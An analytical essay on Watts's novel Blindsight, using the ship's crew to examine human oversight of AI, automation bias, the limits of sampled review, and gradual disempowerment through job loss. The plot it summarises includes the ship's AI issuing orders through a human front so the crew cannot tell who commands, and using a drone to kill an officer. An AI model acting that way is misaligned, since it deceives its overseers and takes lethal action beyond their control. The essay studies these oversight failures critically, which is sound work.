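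Siri is supposed to be able to read what people don't say, but that doesn't help him tell who is making the decisions either. When the crew argue about whether to signal the machines circling the dark body, Sarasti stays silent, and Siri reads "Not yet" in his posture. If the Captain was in control, Siri was attributing a machine's decision to a vampire. The crew's first conversation with Rorschach should have made him more careful, because Susan James chose the words but they went out in the ship's voice, and nobody could have told from the sound that she was talking.

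The arrangement depended on this uncertainty. If people resent taking orders from a machine, as the Captain says, a living commander stops helping once they know he only passes the orders on. But they don't have to be certain that he is in charge. This crew called the AI Captain and joked about Sarasti communing with it, so they had reason to suspect the truth, but never enough to force them to act on it. When the engine fired and someone asked whose orders it was following, Sarasti answered "Mine," and that was enough. Even if he was only relaying the AI's decision, the answer was almost honest, since he did give the order.

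The arrangement worked only in the sense that the crew obeyed, and the Captain may have exaggerated how much they would have minded taking orders from a machine. When Siri reaches the shuttle, he knows the Captain is giving him orders, and he still lets Sarasti's corpse strap him in. This is weak evidence, though, because he is only one frightened man, the order will save his life, and Bates, a human officer, has already ordered him to go.

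## When a human is in charge in name only

Amanda Bates commands the armed robots aboard Theseus, so she officially has more power over dangerous machines than any other human in the crew. But she can't stop the Captain from using one of them to kill Sarasti, and she can barely make it self-destruct afterwards. She still has her rank and her interface, and Siri holds her responsible for what the robot did.

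Oversight is nominal when a person has the authority to approve or stop decisions but can't use it to improve the outcome. It is effective when the person can recognise a bad decision in time and correct it. Bates's oversight is sometimes nominal, either because she lacks time or because she lacks power.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, for an overseer to be effective.

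- *Causal power* is the ability to influence the system in ways that serve the overseer's goals.
- *Epistemic access* is access to the relevant facts, such as what the machine is doing and what will happen if the overseer steps in.
- *Self-control* is the ability to act on one's own judgement and keep one's attention on the job.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting the oversight to work.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers may not be able to stop an ill-intentioned person from overseeing badly, but they can make the work satisfying enough that people are more likely to want to do it well.

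An overseer also needs time, which deserves its own column because a person can have the authority, knowledge and will to stop a machine and still act too late. Time could instead count as part of causal power, since nobody can prevent something that has already happened.

| Overseer | Causal power | Relevant facts | Self-control | Fitting intentions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bates, over her drones | Usually | Good on the ship, poor inside Rorschach | Lost when she hallucinates | Yes | Too little in a fight |
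| Bates, over Sarasti | Can object but not veto | Hears his orders, can't follow his reasons | Yes | Yes | Often enough |
| Sarasti, over the Captain | Unknown | Probably the best of anyone aboard | Depends on a drug, and perhaps on the Captain | Unknown | Probably |
| Siri, over the crew | Can only report | Reads people, doesn't understand their work | Mistakes his own opinions for theirs | Wants to observe, not correct | His reports don't get out |
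| Mission Control, over the mission | Almost none after launch | Whatever reaches Earth | Presumably | Wants Earth to survive, and may want to look in charge | Fourteen months too late |

Sarasti's row involves the most guesswork, because the Captain may have been his partner or his master. Siri does worst, but nobody sent him to correct anything. Bates is the only one whose job is to keep machines from doing harm, and she comes closest to meeting the conditions.

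### Bates and her drones

Siri asks Bates whether the drones could manage without her interface. She says they run themselves perfectly well and react faster without a human in the network. "I'm more of a safety precaution," she tells him.

A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't improve performance, as a fuse is for a lamp. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and also accounts for the risks that human intervention introduces. By that standard, Bates is worth keeping in command if she prevents more harm than she causes by slowing the drones down or giving them bad orders.

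Szpindel doubts that she does. He likes her, but he doesn't want his life to depend on electronic reflexes that have to wait for human ones. He thinks the planners put a person in the network because they couldn't admit that the troops were smarter than the generals. When Siri starts to defend the arrangement, Szpindel says that people always mention the accidental wars a human with the final say might have prevented, but never how many wars humans have started on purpose because they had it.

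His reply shows that the usual argument includes only one side of the comparison, but he doesn't supply the other. It is hard to count accidental wars that somebody prevented, or deliberate wars that a machine would not have started.

Inside Rorschach, his worry comes true. Its magnetic fields twice convince Bates that God is speaking to her. While she is in this state, the drones she controls stagger out of position and point their weapons uncomfortably close to the crew. Having power over the drones when she can't control herself is worse than having no power. Taking her out of the network wouldn't have made the drones safe, though. The fields wreck drones as well as people, and every drone the crew had sent exploring without a cable had failed to come back.

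One of the drones also kills a scrambler without an order from Bates. During a later visit, the scrambler drifts between Siri and the drone assigned to protect him. Siri can't see it, and he finds the drone's guns pointing at him. Bates tells him to keep still. The scrambler knocks the drone aside and scurries along the wall over their heads, and one of the drones kills it with microwaves. Bates could hardly react faster, shutting that drone down before it has finished putting its weapon away, but the scrambler is already dead.

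Sascha asks whether the drones sometimes act on their own, and Bates says not when they are slaved to her. Once they are outside, she throws the drone that fired without orders into space and has the others shoot it until only vapour is left. This is a sensible precaution, but it destroys the best evidence of why the drone fired. She had plugged her suit into it beforehand, so she may have copied its records. Back on the ship, she says something switched on its autonomous targeting, and that this was as random as a coin toss.

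Cunningham, the new biologist, objects that the shot was too precise to be random. But its precision is consistent with Bates's explanation, because a random fault could switch on a targeting system that then aims very well. A reader who knows what the Captain later does with another drone may suspect the Captain here too, although nothing in the scene establishes that. Bates can't rule it out either, because she doesn't know who else can activate the drones she has the power to switch off.

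Bates's habit of inspecting new drones by eye doesn't help with this, because she is repeating a test the machines have already done better. Szpindel's similar check is more useful. The medical pods are supposed to treat the crew's radiation damage automatically, but he takes a drop of Siri's blood anyway, to keep the ship on its toes, as he puts it. He finds small clusters of cells turning cancerous in Siri's head, bladder and kidney. The pod had repaired 99.9% of the damage and left these. Szpindel has his own instruments and the training to interpret their readings, so he can learn something that the pod's all-clear doesn't show.

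### The decision that made her name

The best argument for having Bates aboard is something she did years earlier, as a lieutenant in her first field command. The enemy were Realists, saboteurs who attack the technology that lets people abandon the physical world for a simulated one. Four men on Bates's side had captured some of them and were torturing them to death for fun. Two prisoners were dead and a third was badly hurt when Bates sent for the last one, who had killed more than a hundred people.

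Bates put a loaded microwave pistol on the table. She said the four men were in the next room, disarmed, and that nobody would monitor the room for sixty seconds or hold the prisoner responsible for what happened there. The prisoner aimed at Bates first. Bates replied that shooting her would waste an opportunity. The prisoner went next door and killed the four men, then talked with Bates.

Siri invented the prisoner's thoughts in this scene, but he says the results are on record. The third-largest Realist group in the hemisphere agreed to a ceasefire. Terrorist activity in the affected territories immediately fell by 46%, and the group called off several operations, including some that threatened three of the sites that store the bodies of people living in the simulation.

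According to Siri, an officer in Bates's position was supposed to punish the men behind closed doors, if at all, and never let the enemy see disagreement in the ranks. A machine that had learned from earlier officers would probably have done the same. Bates saw that the prisoner had no reason to believe anything her side said, even a promise, so she gave up on getting information and tried to make peace.

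She also met all five conditions that day. She had the authority to open the door, knew what the men had done, kept her nerve with a gun pointed at her face, wanted to stop the killing and could take as long as she needed. So she was in a position to change the course of a war, whereas on Theseus she can do little more than switch off a drone.

But this example is awkward for supporters of oversight, because Bates succeeded by escaping it. She arranged for the monitoring to be switched off, and her superiors would presumably have stopped her if they had known. They sentenced her to death and let her live only after the story leaked and made her a hero. If an AI had switched off the cameras and let a prisoner execute four soldiers, few people would take the ceasefire as proof that it deserved more independence. The gamble could also have failed, since the prisoner might have shot Bates, or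 talked for an hour and then resumed the bombings.

The episode shows that the people at the top can be wrong about what they should be trying to achieve, and that someone closer to events may notice. It doesn't show that only a human could have made the decision. Bates knew what would earn another human's trust, and that skill may be useless with Rorschach.

### Why nobody questions Sarasti

On Theseus, Bates is much more deferential. She tells Siri that Sarasti is in charge for a reason, and that there isn't much point in questioning his orders when everyone else is "about a hundred IQ points short of understanding the answer". After Sascha sensibly asks whether they should be more careful about approaching an invisible object thirty kilometres across, Szpindel says they wouldn't need vampires if people could second-guess them, and nobody answers her question.

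Bates still questions Sarasti sometimes. Before one visit to Rorschach, he says the crew will have thirty-seven minutes. Nobody can work out where the number comes from, and only Bates dares to ask. "You can't follow," he tells her. The crew seem to leave well before the time is up, so they don't find out whether he was right.

He may have been telling the truth, but she could have asked other questions, such as what he expected to happen after thirty-seven minutes, or what would be a sign that they should leave sooner. She could have understood and used either answer without following his calculation. She can also tell him things he doesn't know, because she has been inside Rorschach and he hasn't.

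Superior intelligence doesn't settle what the crew should risk, either. Sarasti sends Siri into Rorschach partly as a decoy. He may be much better than Bates at predicting how likely Siri is to die, but that doesn't make him the authority on how much Siri's life is worth. His hundred-point IQ advantage over Bates is a good reason to trust his predictions, but not to leave him all the decisions about whom to put in danger.

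When she does object, Sarasti can use her objection for his own purposes. After a trapdoor in Rorschach snaps shut and Szpindel dies, she says the crew can't continue without knowing how many trapdoors there are and whether they can move. To her surprise and delight, Sarasti agrees. He proposes to find out by bursting the tent over their entrance. She asks whether they want to risk provoking or killing the inhabitants. He concedes that Rorschach might take it as a hostile act, so he waits until the ship is at its greatest distance before bursting the tent.

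Bates has influenced the decision, but against her own goals, so she hasn't shown causal power in the sense Sterz and colleagues require. Sarasti may still have been right. Rorschach doesn't retaliate, and the crew learn that it closes a large wound slowly and without using trapdoors, which helps them plan the next raid. But a good decision doesn't turn nominal oversight into effective oversight, because Bates would have been just as unable to stop the experiment if it had been a terrible mistake.

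### How people supervise machines in practice

People who supervise algorithms have difficulties like Bates's. Ben Green reviewed the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). These policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's errors and biases and to make exceptions where its rules are too rigid. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do this reliably. He also argues that the policies do harm by making governments feel safe adopting algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and by reducing the accountability of vendors and policymakers when something goes wrong.

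Szpindel makes much the same complaint about the planners who put Bates in the network. If he is right, her presence lets them say that a human controls the killer robots, whether or not she can control them.

When an automated system fails, the human in such an arrangement can take the blame despite having had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly a plane they suddenly didn't understand.

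Cunningham treats Bates this way at the briefing after the scrambler's death. "Did you have to shoot it with microwaves?" he asks, although she didn't shoot it. Siri does the same when he accuses her of killing Sarasti. Blaming her is natural, since she is in charge of the drones and a drone did it, but it draws attention away from whoever designed a network in which a drone could fire without her.

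*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain where people alone beat the AI and to lose where the AI alone beat people. This fits what Bates says about response times, and it suggests that adding her to a decision Sarasti makes better would usually make it worse. But the experiments used AI systems that are now old, and they measured performance on a task, not the value of having a person who can stop a rare disaster.

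Newer evidence suggests that overseers fail partly because they stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers were given briefs that might contain a wrong figure. The reviewers appear to have been language models following a prompt, so the results may not carry over to people. The drafter made mistakes 30% of the time. When the prompt stated this error rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

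Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The prompt put the cost of a wrong figure at 600 minutes, so the average loss per draft was

0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes.

The reviewers weren't bad at recognising mistakes. Across the whole experiment, every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 errors that escaped did so because the review never looked at such a line. (The experimenters had planted the errors, which can make detection look easier than it is.)

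Bates knows Sarasti's reputation, which is superb, but not his error rate. If she reacts as those reviewers did, she will check him least where she trusts him most, whether or not he has earned that trust. Telling her to be careful might not be enough. *Counting the Bandages* cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) in which language models reviewing computer code missed problems because of misleading information attached to it. Removing the information restored their performance, but warning them about it didn't. The equivalent on Theseus would be to show Bates an order without telling her who gave it, but she could guess.

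### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act tries to rule out oversight in name only. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

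These duties cover most of the table's columns. A manufacturer can install a stop button and explain what the system does. It is harder to guarantee that the person beside the button will be paying attention, have time to press it and be willing to do so even if it annoys a manager. Green's objection also applies to this law if regulators accept the button and the job title as proof that oversight works. They could instead ask for a test in which someone introduces errors without warning and counts how many the overseer catches.

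An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Bates's drones wouldn't have to comply anyway, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### The arithmetic of review

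Even a competent, attentive and well-meaning overseer may have too many decisions to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), a long-term study of a company's "2x" mandate, describes this problem in its title.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose that each makes one consequential decision an hour and that a person needs five minutes to review it. (Both figures are assumptions.) The number of people reviewing at any moment would have to be

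30,000 × 5 / 60 = 2,500.

The agents run all 168 hours of the week and each reviewer works 40, so full coverage would take 10,500 people, without allowing for holidays. If each agent made a decision every six minutes instead, it would take 105,000.

The job would also be very dull. Each reviewer would check 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 were bad, a reviewer would see a bad one about every ten working days. It would be hard to stay alert for long, and a reviewer who stopped reading would still look just as productive.

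Reviewers could check a random sample instead. If they looked at 2% of the decisions, 50 people on duty at any moment would be enough, and they would check 600 an hour. *Counting the Bandages* recommends leaving the rest alone only after enough consecutive clean checks to put the upper bound on the error rate below what the company will accept. A bound of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks, which the 50 reviewers could finish in five hours. They would need almost seven months to do the 3 million checks for a bound of one in a million. The company might well have replaced the model by then, and the count would have to start again.

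Reviewing a sample of decisions can show how often they go wrong, but it is unlikely to stop any particular bad one. If the agents made one disastrous decision a day, the reviewers would catch about one in fifty of them.

A company could therefore review only the decisions where a mistake would be serious. If these were 1% of 30,000 decisions an hour, 300 reviewers could each spend a full hour on one. But at that rate, a machine would have to pick them out. If it missed 2% of the serious decisions, six an hour, or 144 a day, would go through without review.

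Sarasti does this sorting on Theseus. Answering the laser and launching the first probe were probably the most consequential decisions since the crew left home, but he mentioned them only at the briefing, when it was too late for anyone to review them. Whoever chooses what overseers see has a good deal of power over them, even if the overseers can veto everything they are shown.

That leaves the slow veto, which is a person's right to hold up a decision that can wait. It would have been useless when the drone fired at the scrambler. It can be valuable elsewhere even if the person with the veto is usually wrong. Suppose that Sarasti gives 1,000 orders and 50 are mistakes. Bates objects to 40 of the mistakes, but also to 190 of the 950 good orders. Only 17% of her objections are then justified, which makes her sound like a nuisance. If each objection blocked the order, she would prevent 40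 mistakes at the price of 190 good orders. This is worth doing if a mistake does more than

190 / 40 = 4.75

times as much harm as blocking a good order.

In a firefight, blocking a good order could kill everyone, so Bates shouldn't have a veto there. When an order could start a war and little is lost by waiting, a mistake may be hundreds of times worse than a delay. Blocking a good order does even less harm if her veto only forces Sarasti to wait and explain himself, because he can then repeat the order.

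The decision to burst the tent was of this kind. The ship first had to coast out to its greatest distance from Rorschach, and Siri counted down the last fifteen minutes. Bates knew what Sarasti planned to do, had thought about the danger and had told him her objections. She had plenty of time to say no, but under the mission's rules she had no right to.

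## What is left for unaugmented people

Bates has no right to refuse Sarasti's orders, but she has a job, and most people on the Earth she left don't seem to. Siri says humanity had become "redundant in unprecedented numbers". He and his friend Robert Paglino are working professionals, which he calls a status from another age. The novel gives no unemployment figures, and its information about the economy comes mostly from passing remarks by Siri, his former girlfriend, his mother and the ship's second biologist.

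### How people lost their jobs

When Chelsea meets Siri, she introduces herself as a former neuroaesthetician who is now "a parasite on the Body Economic", thanks to cutting-edge genes and machines. Siri replies that he is an indentured servant to the same genes and machines. They are flirting, but they also seem to mean it.

Part of Chelsea's old job was to make couples more compatible. Paglino admits there isn't much of a market for this any more, and Siri is surprised that there is one at all, because hardly anyone has a partner. People get sex and company from simulations, which have no needs of their own. Machines put Chelsea out of work by giving her customers something they preferred to each other, not by doing her job better. This is a worrying example for anyone who expects that people will always pay for human company.

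Nobody in the novel seems to go hungry as a result. Siri calls the economy "post-scarcity", meaning it can provide for everyone without most people's labour. Even so, preparing for another alien visit nearly bankrupts it. He says other ships can carry unneeded deckhands if people need "some pretense of usefulness", but Theseus "wasted no mass on self-esteem".

Even the crew of Theseus can't be sure they are irreplaceable. The ship's factory could eventually build another Theseus, and some people wondered whether it could build another crew. The official answer was no, because no machine could yet reconstruct the connections in a human brain. Siri believes this, but only because he thinks his employers would never have sent whole people if they'd had a cheaper alternative.

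### Heaven

Siri's mother, Helen, has retired to Heaven, where she can have anything she imagines. Getting in takes a fifteen-minute operation and a socket in the neck. The staff then put the resident's body in storage. They say everything is reversible, but Siri doesn't know of anyone who has come back.

Heaven uses Helen's spare brain capacity, but she doesn't have to know or decide anything, and presumably any healthy brain would do.

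When Siri visits to say goodbye, his mother complains that his father, Jim, kept working when he didn't need to. She says Jim was qualified for plenty of other things that had "been redundant for years". People her age once had to work to make ends meet, but she considers it a kind of abuse to keep working by choice and leave your family for months at a time. Siri can't believe she hates Jim for failing to become unnecessary, and tells her it isn't Jim's fault that planetary security is still an essential service.

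Her complaint is more reasonable than Siri makes it sound. She raised a difficult child largely on her own, and since nobody has to work, her husband couldn't say he was away for the money. Siri thinks she really left because she couldn't bear to look at the boy who had replaced her son. If so, redundancy made leaving easier but wasn't her reason.

Siri doesn't think Heaven has made her happy either. She can fill it with admirers, but she knows that real people outside think whatever they like about her.

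### What it costs to stay employed

Siri tells Robert Cunningham, the biologist who replaced Szpindel, that nobody forced him to have his senses rewired. Cunningham agrees that he could have let someone pack his brain into Heaven instead. "We can be utterly useless," he says, "or we can try and compete" with vampires, artificial beings and AIs. He had told Siri during training that people who don't keep retraining are obsolete within a month, and that retraining means having their bodies reconfigured. After that they are good for nothing but "Heaven or dictation". (The dictation is a dig at Siri.)

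*Network Ecologies* argues that Cunningham's choice is really an imperative for anyone who refuses to be lulled into contentment. Szpindel, however, regards his own surgery as a choice. He pities vampires because they had no say in what they are, whereas he and his colleagues at least "chose the add-ons".

Both of them could be right. Suppose two equally good biologists want the same post, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. Augmentation costs 4 in pain and lost sensation, and an augmented candidate always beats an unaugmented one. If both or neither are augmented, the employer tosses a coin. With these invented figures, each candidate can expect:

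| | Rival stays unaugmented | Rival augments |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unaugmented | 5 | 0 |
| Augment | 6 | 1 |

Augmenting leaves each rival better off by 1, whatever the other does. So both augment, though nobody forces them to, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 5 by refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table leaves out the people who benefit from a biologist who can see in ultrasound, and anyone who enjoys new senses. It also leaves out Cunningham's month. If the winner has to pay for another upgrade every few weeks to keep the post, the post soon isn't worth having. Augmentation can therefore help someone keep up with rivals for a while, but it is a poor way to keep up with machines, which can be improved without a sacrifice like Cunningham's loss of touch.

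### Whether the Singularity has already happened

Siri suspects that the Singularity has already happened, but he also says it had been about to happen for almost fifty years, until somebody like his clients at the Kurzweil Institute could run human minds as software.

"Singularity" can mean the arrival of software people, which hasn't happened, or the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding, which has, since nobody on Siri's Earth can follow the most advanced computers. People waiting for the first could easily miss the second, especially if they have synthesists, because an official who gets a readable report every week has little reason to dwell on the fact that he couldn't have understood the original.

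When Bates asked Siri whether software could do his job, he never said that it couldn't.

Software can already do part of Siri's job. The OpenAI model behind the October 2026 manuscripts wrote up its own results, though not always readably. Siri also reads the specialists' posture and hesitations, but a machine could presumably do that with a camera. His job would then be safe only as long as his clients wanted a human to do it.

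### From losing work to losing power

Siri never sets out how ordinary people lost control of their world, but his account suggests an argument:

1. Competition rewards people who augment themselves.
2. People who don't augment themselves lose their work to those who do, and to machines.
3. Once they are out of work, they lose the knowledge they would need to judge important decisions.
4. They then lose the power to change those decisions.

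*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that real AI could gradually take away people's influence over the systems that run society, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Current trends and incentives might be enough to cause it, without a sudden leap in what AI can do or an openly hostile machine. Preventing it would take research, regulation and international coordination.

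*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks such a scenario into stages. Capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic needs. Much of the remedy is therefore to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met.

Watts imagines a world that has done the last of these and still ends badly, which seems to be the novel's most useful contribution to the debate. A guaranteed living would have saved the people in the 2025 scenario from destitution, but Helen has everything she could ask for and no influence over anything outside Heaven.

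One objection is that the scenario depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two accounts of gradual change, including Kulveit's, and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to question, since a war, a shortage or a technical dead end could interrupt progress for years.

But a pause in AI progress might not protect people's jobs. In *Blindsight*, AI research has been stalled for decades and people have stopped exploring beyond the asteroids, yet most people are redundant because the existing machines are good enough to replace them. A pause would help only if it came before machines reached that level. The novel isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it does show that the scenario is coherent without constant progress.

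### Whether everyone has to compete

People might refuse to join the race, as they do in *Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a very short story written as an editorial in a scientific journal. It appeared in *Nature*, and Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.

In the story, a gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than anyone else and share their findings by digital neural transfer. Parents who choose the therapy for a child must then either let the child join metahuman culture and grow incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out of it, which for a metahuman is a terrible deprivation. Almost no parents choose the therapy any more.

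Metahumans are much better at science, so the therapy does give a competitive advantage. Parents turn it down because they want children they can talk to. Siri's parents might have sympathised, since the surgery that saved their son's life left his mother feeling that he was a different person.

Refusing is harder on Siri's Earth. Paglino's parents refused to have him genetically improved because they believed people shouldn't tamper with God's work. Other children beat him up for it, and as an adult he made up the difference with implants and determination. Parents are more likely to refuse if the child can still have a decent life, as children apparently can in Chiang's world. But refusing wouldn't protect anybody's job from machines, which can be built whatever parents decide.

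### Whether the unaugmented lose their work

Even people who are worse at everything can have something to sell, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an augmented specialist can make 20 diagnoses or write 10 letters in an hour, while a baseline can make one diagnosis or write five letters. The specialist gives up two diagnoses for each letter she writes, but the baseline gives up only a fifth of one. Both gain if the baseline writes the letters and sells her each one for something worth more than a fifth of a diagnosis and less than two.

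The argument shows that the baseline can find work, but not that anybody could live on the pay. Suppose a machine writes as many letters in one hour as a baseline writes in 20. An employer who could rent the machine wouldn't pay the baseline more than a twentieth of what the machine costs:

highest hourly wage = price of a machine hour / 20.

| Price of a machine hour | Highest wage for a baseline |
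|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 |
| $100 | $5 |
| $10 | 50 cents |

If machines are scarce and researchers are bidding for every hour of machine time, the baseline human can earn a good living from letters. As factories build more machines, the price of an hour falls towards the cost of making and running them, and the baseline human's wage falls with it. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect people to keep working while machines are expensive, but a much weaker one once machines are cheap.

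None of this applies if the customer wants a person. People still watch human chess players, although computers have been better for decades. This demand could support a lot of jobs, and it seems to be why Siri still has one. But Chelsea's customers lost interest in other people once they had a substitute, and there also have to be enough people left to want human work. On his way home, Siri listens to radio traffic from the inner solar system and can't remember when he last heard music.

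In his notes to the novel, Watts goes further and suggests that even the conscious mind is mostly unnecessary, except possibly for art. Under routine conditions, he argues, it only approves decisions the rest of the brain has already made and believes they were its own. If he is right, augmented specialists are in much the same position as everyone else. He calls this a thought experiment and hopes that consciousness is worth having.

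He also anticipates the reply that humans can't be so unfit if they haven't died out, and points out that the same could have been said of dodos a thousand years ago. The argument that workers have always found new jobs is similar. That record is evidence, but it comes from a time when workers still did plenty of things better than any machine.

The labour market of 2026 looks little like Siri's Earth. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", but they also found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

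These findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years, and from now on each year's intake is 19% smaller and never catches up. After ten years, the smaller intakes make up about a quarter of the profession, which has shrunk by only

0.25 × 19% ≈ 5%.

Hardly anyone already employed would notice, while a graduate looking for a first job would notice immediately.

But AI may not be the cause. The jobs most exposed to it are mostly done at a computer, so people can often do them from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners who won't have a colleague beside them. Comparing different kinds of job could help tell the two explanations apart. If AI is responsible, young people should also be losing ground in exposed jobs that have to be done on site. If remote work is responsible, they should be losing ground in jobs that people do from home but AI can't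 do well. The 19% figure is a reason to watch what happens to young workers, but it is far from showing that people in general are becoming redundant.

### Whether people without work stop understanding

People keep what they know when they lose their jobs. A retired engineer can still tell whether a bridge is badly designed, and people without work have more time to read. Having a job doesn't guarantee understanding either, since Siri and the officials who rely on his reports are all employed and still don't understand what he reports.

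The danger is greater for people who never get to practise. If firms stop hiring beginners because machines do their work, in 20 years nobody may have the experience to check the machines. The gap among young workers matters more for this reason than for its effect on total employment.

People may also stop paying attention. Helen has only a vague idea of what the Fireflies were, although they were the most important event in human history. She says people in Heaven don't get much news from outside. Nobody appears to be hiding it from her, and her mind works as well as it ever did, but she no longer has any reason to ask.

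Chiang's story is an editorial set 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to the journal. Some human scientists have left science, and the rest still try to work out what the metahumans have discovered. Mathematicians reading OpenAI's manuscripts in October 2026 were doing much the same for a few hundred problems.

The editorial argues that this is legitimate science and that metahumans might overlook something ordinary people need. Chiang's example is a therapy that would let adults upgrade their minds gradually and so bridge the gap between the two cultures. A metahuman might never think to look for one. The editorial ends by noting that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were "no smarter than we".

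The imaginary editors have an interest in saying this, since their journal has nothing else to publish. The story's original title is less flattering to them, because it alludes to the dogs in the Gospel of Matthew that eat what falls from their masters' table. But the editors have a good point about needs, because knowing far more about brains doesn't tell the metahumans what it is like to have a child you can no longer talk to.

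The scientists have also kept more than they seem to realise. Herche and Kern's *Scientists and Their Discoveries* traces the idea of science as a last uncharted frontier to colonial fantasies of progress. On that view, being first is a large part of what the scientists miss. Coming second may hurt their pride, but it doesn't stop them from understanding a result or objecting to how somebody uses it. They are much better placed than Siri's readers because they are at least trying to follow the science themselves.

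### Whether people nobody needs lose their power

People don't need to be useful to have power. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and a shareholder can sack an engineer whose work he doesn't understand. Siri's clients include people he calls "powerful know-nothings", and their ignorance doesn't seem to have harmed them. Before Theseus left, there were rumours of a ship full of politicians and chief executives following behind, ready to move to the front if the aliens turned out to be friendly.

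Being useful doesn't guarantee power either. Vampires are probably the most capable workers on Earth, yet humans control them through the drug they depend on. The Realists, by contrast, have little to offer the economy that runs Heaven, but they are dangerous enough that robot sentries at its doors search for them.

So the last step in the argument doesn't follow automatically. People who aren't needed can keep their power as long as they have votes, property or some other hold over the people and machines that do the work.

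Whether they can keep it indefinitely is less clear. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a selfish reason to listen to them. If machines supplied both, its laws, habits and conscience might last for generations, but it would lose very little by ignoring people, who could lose their influence even if elections continued. The case made in *Gradual Disempowerment* seems strongest here, because a right is much easier to erode when the powerful lose nothing by ignoring it. Siri's Earth suggests that a hold based on force can fail too, since the vampires appear to have escaped human control.

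Helen has given up a job and a vote, and she also depends on other people to look after her body. Heaven is rumoured to save space by cutting off limbs its residents don't need. Siri doesn't know whether this is true, and Helen would have no way to check. The staff had promised to keep her muscles exercised so that she could return to the physical world if Heaven ever broke down. About fourteen years into his journey home, Siri learns from his father that Heaven has failed, possibly through sabotage, and that Helen is dead.
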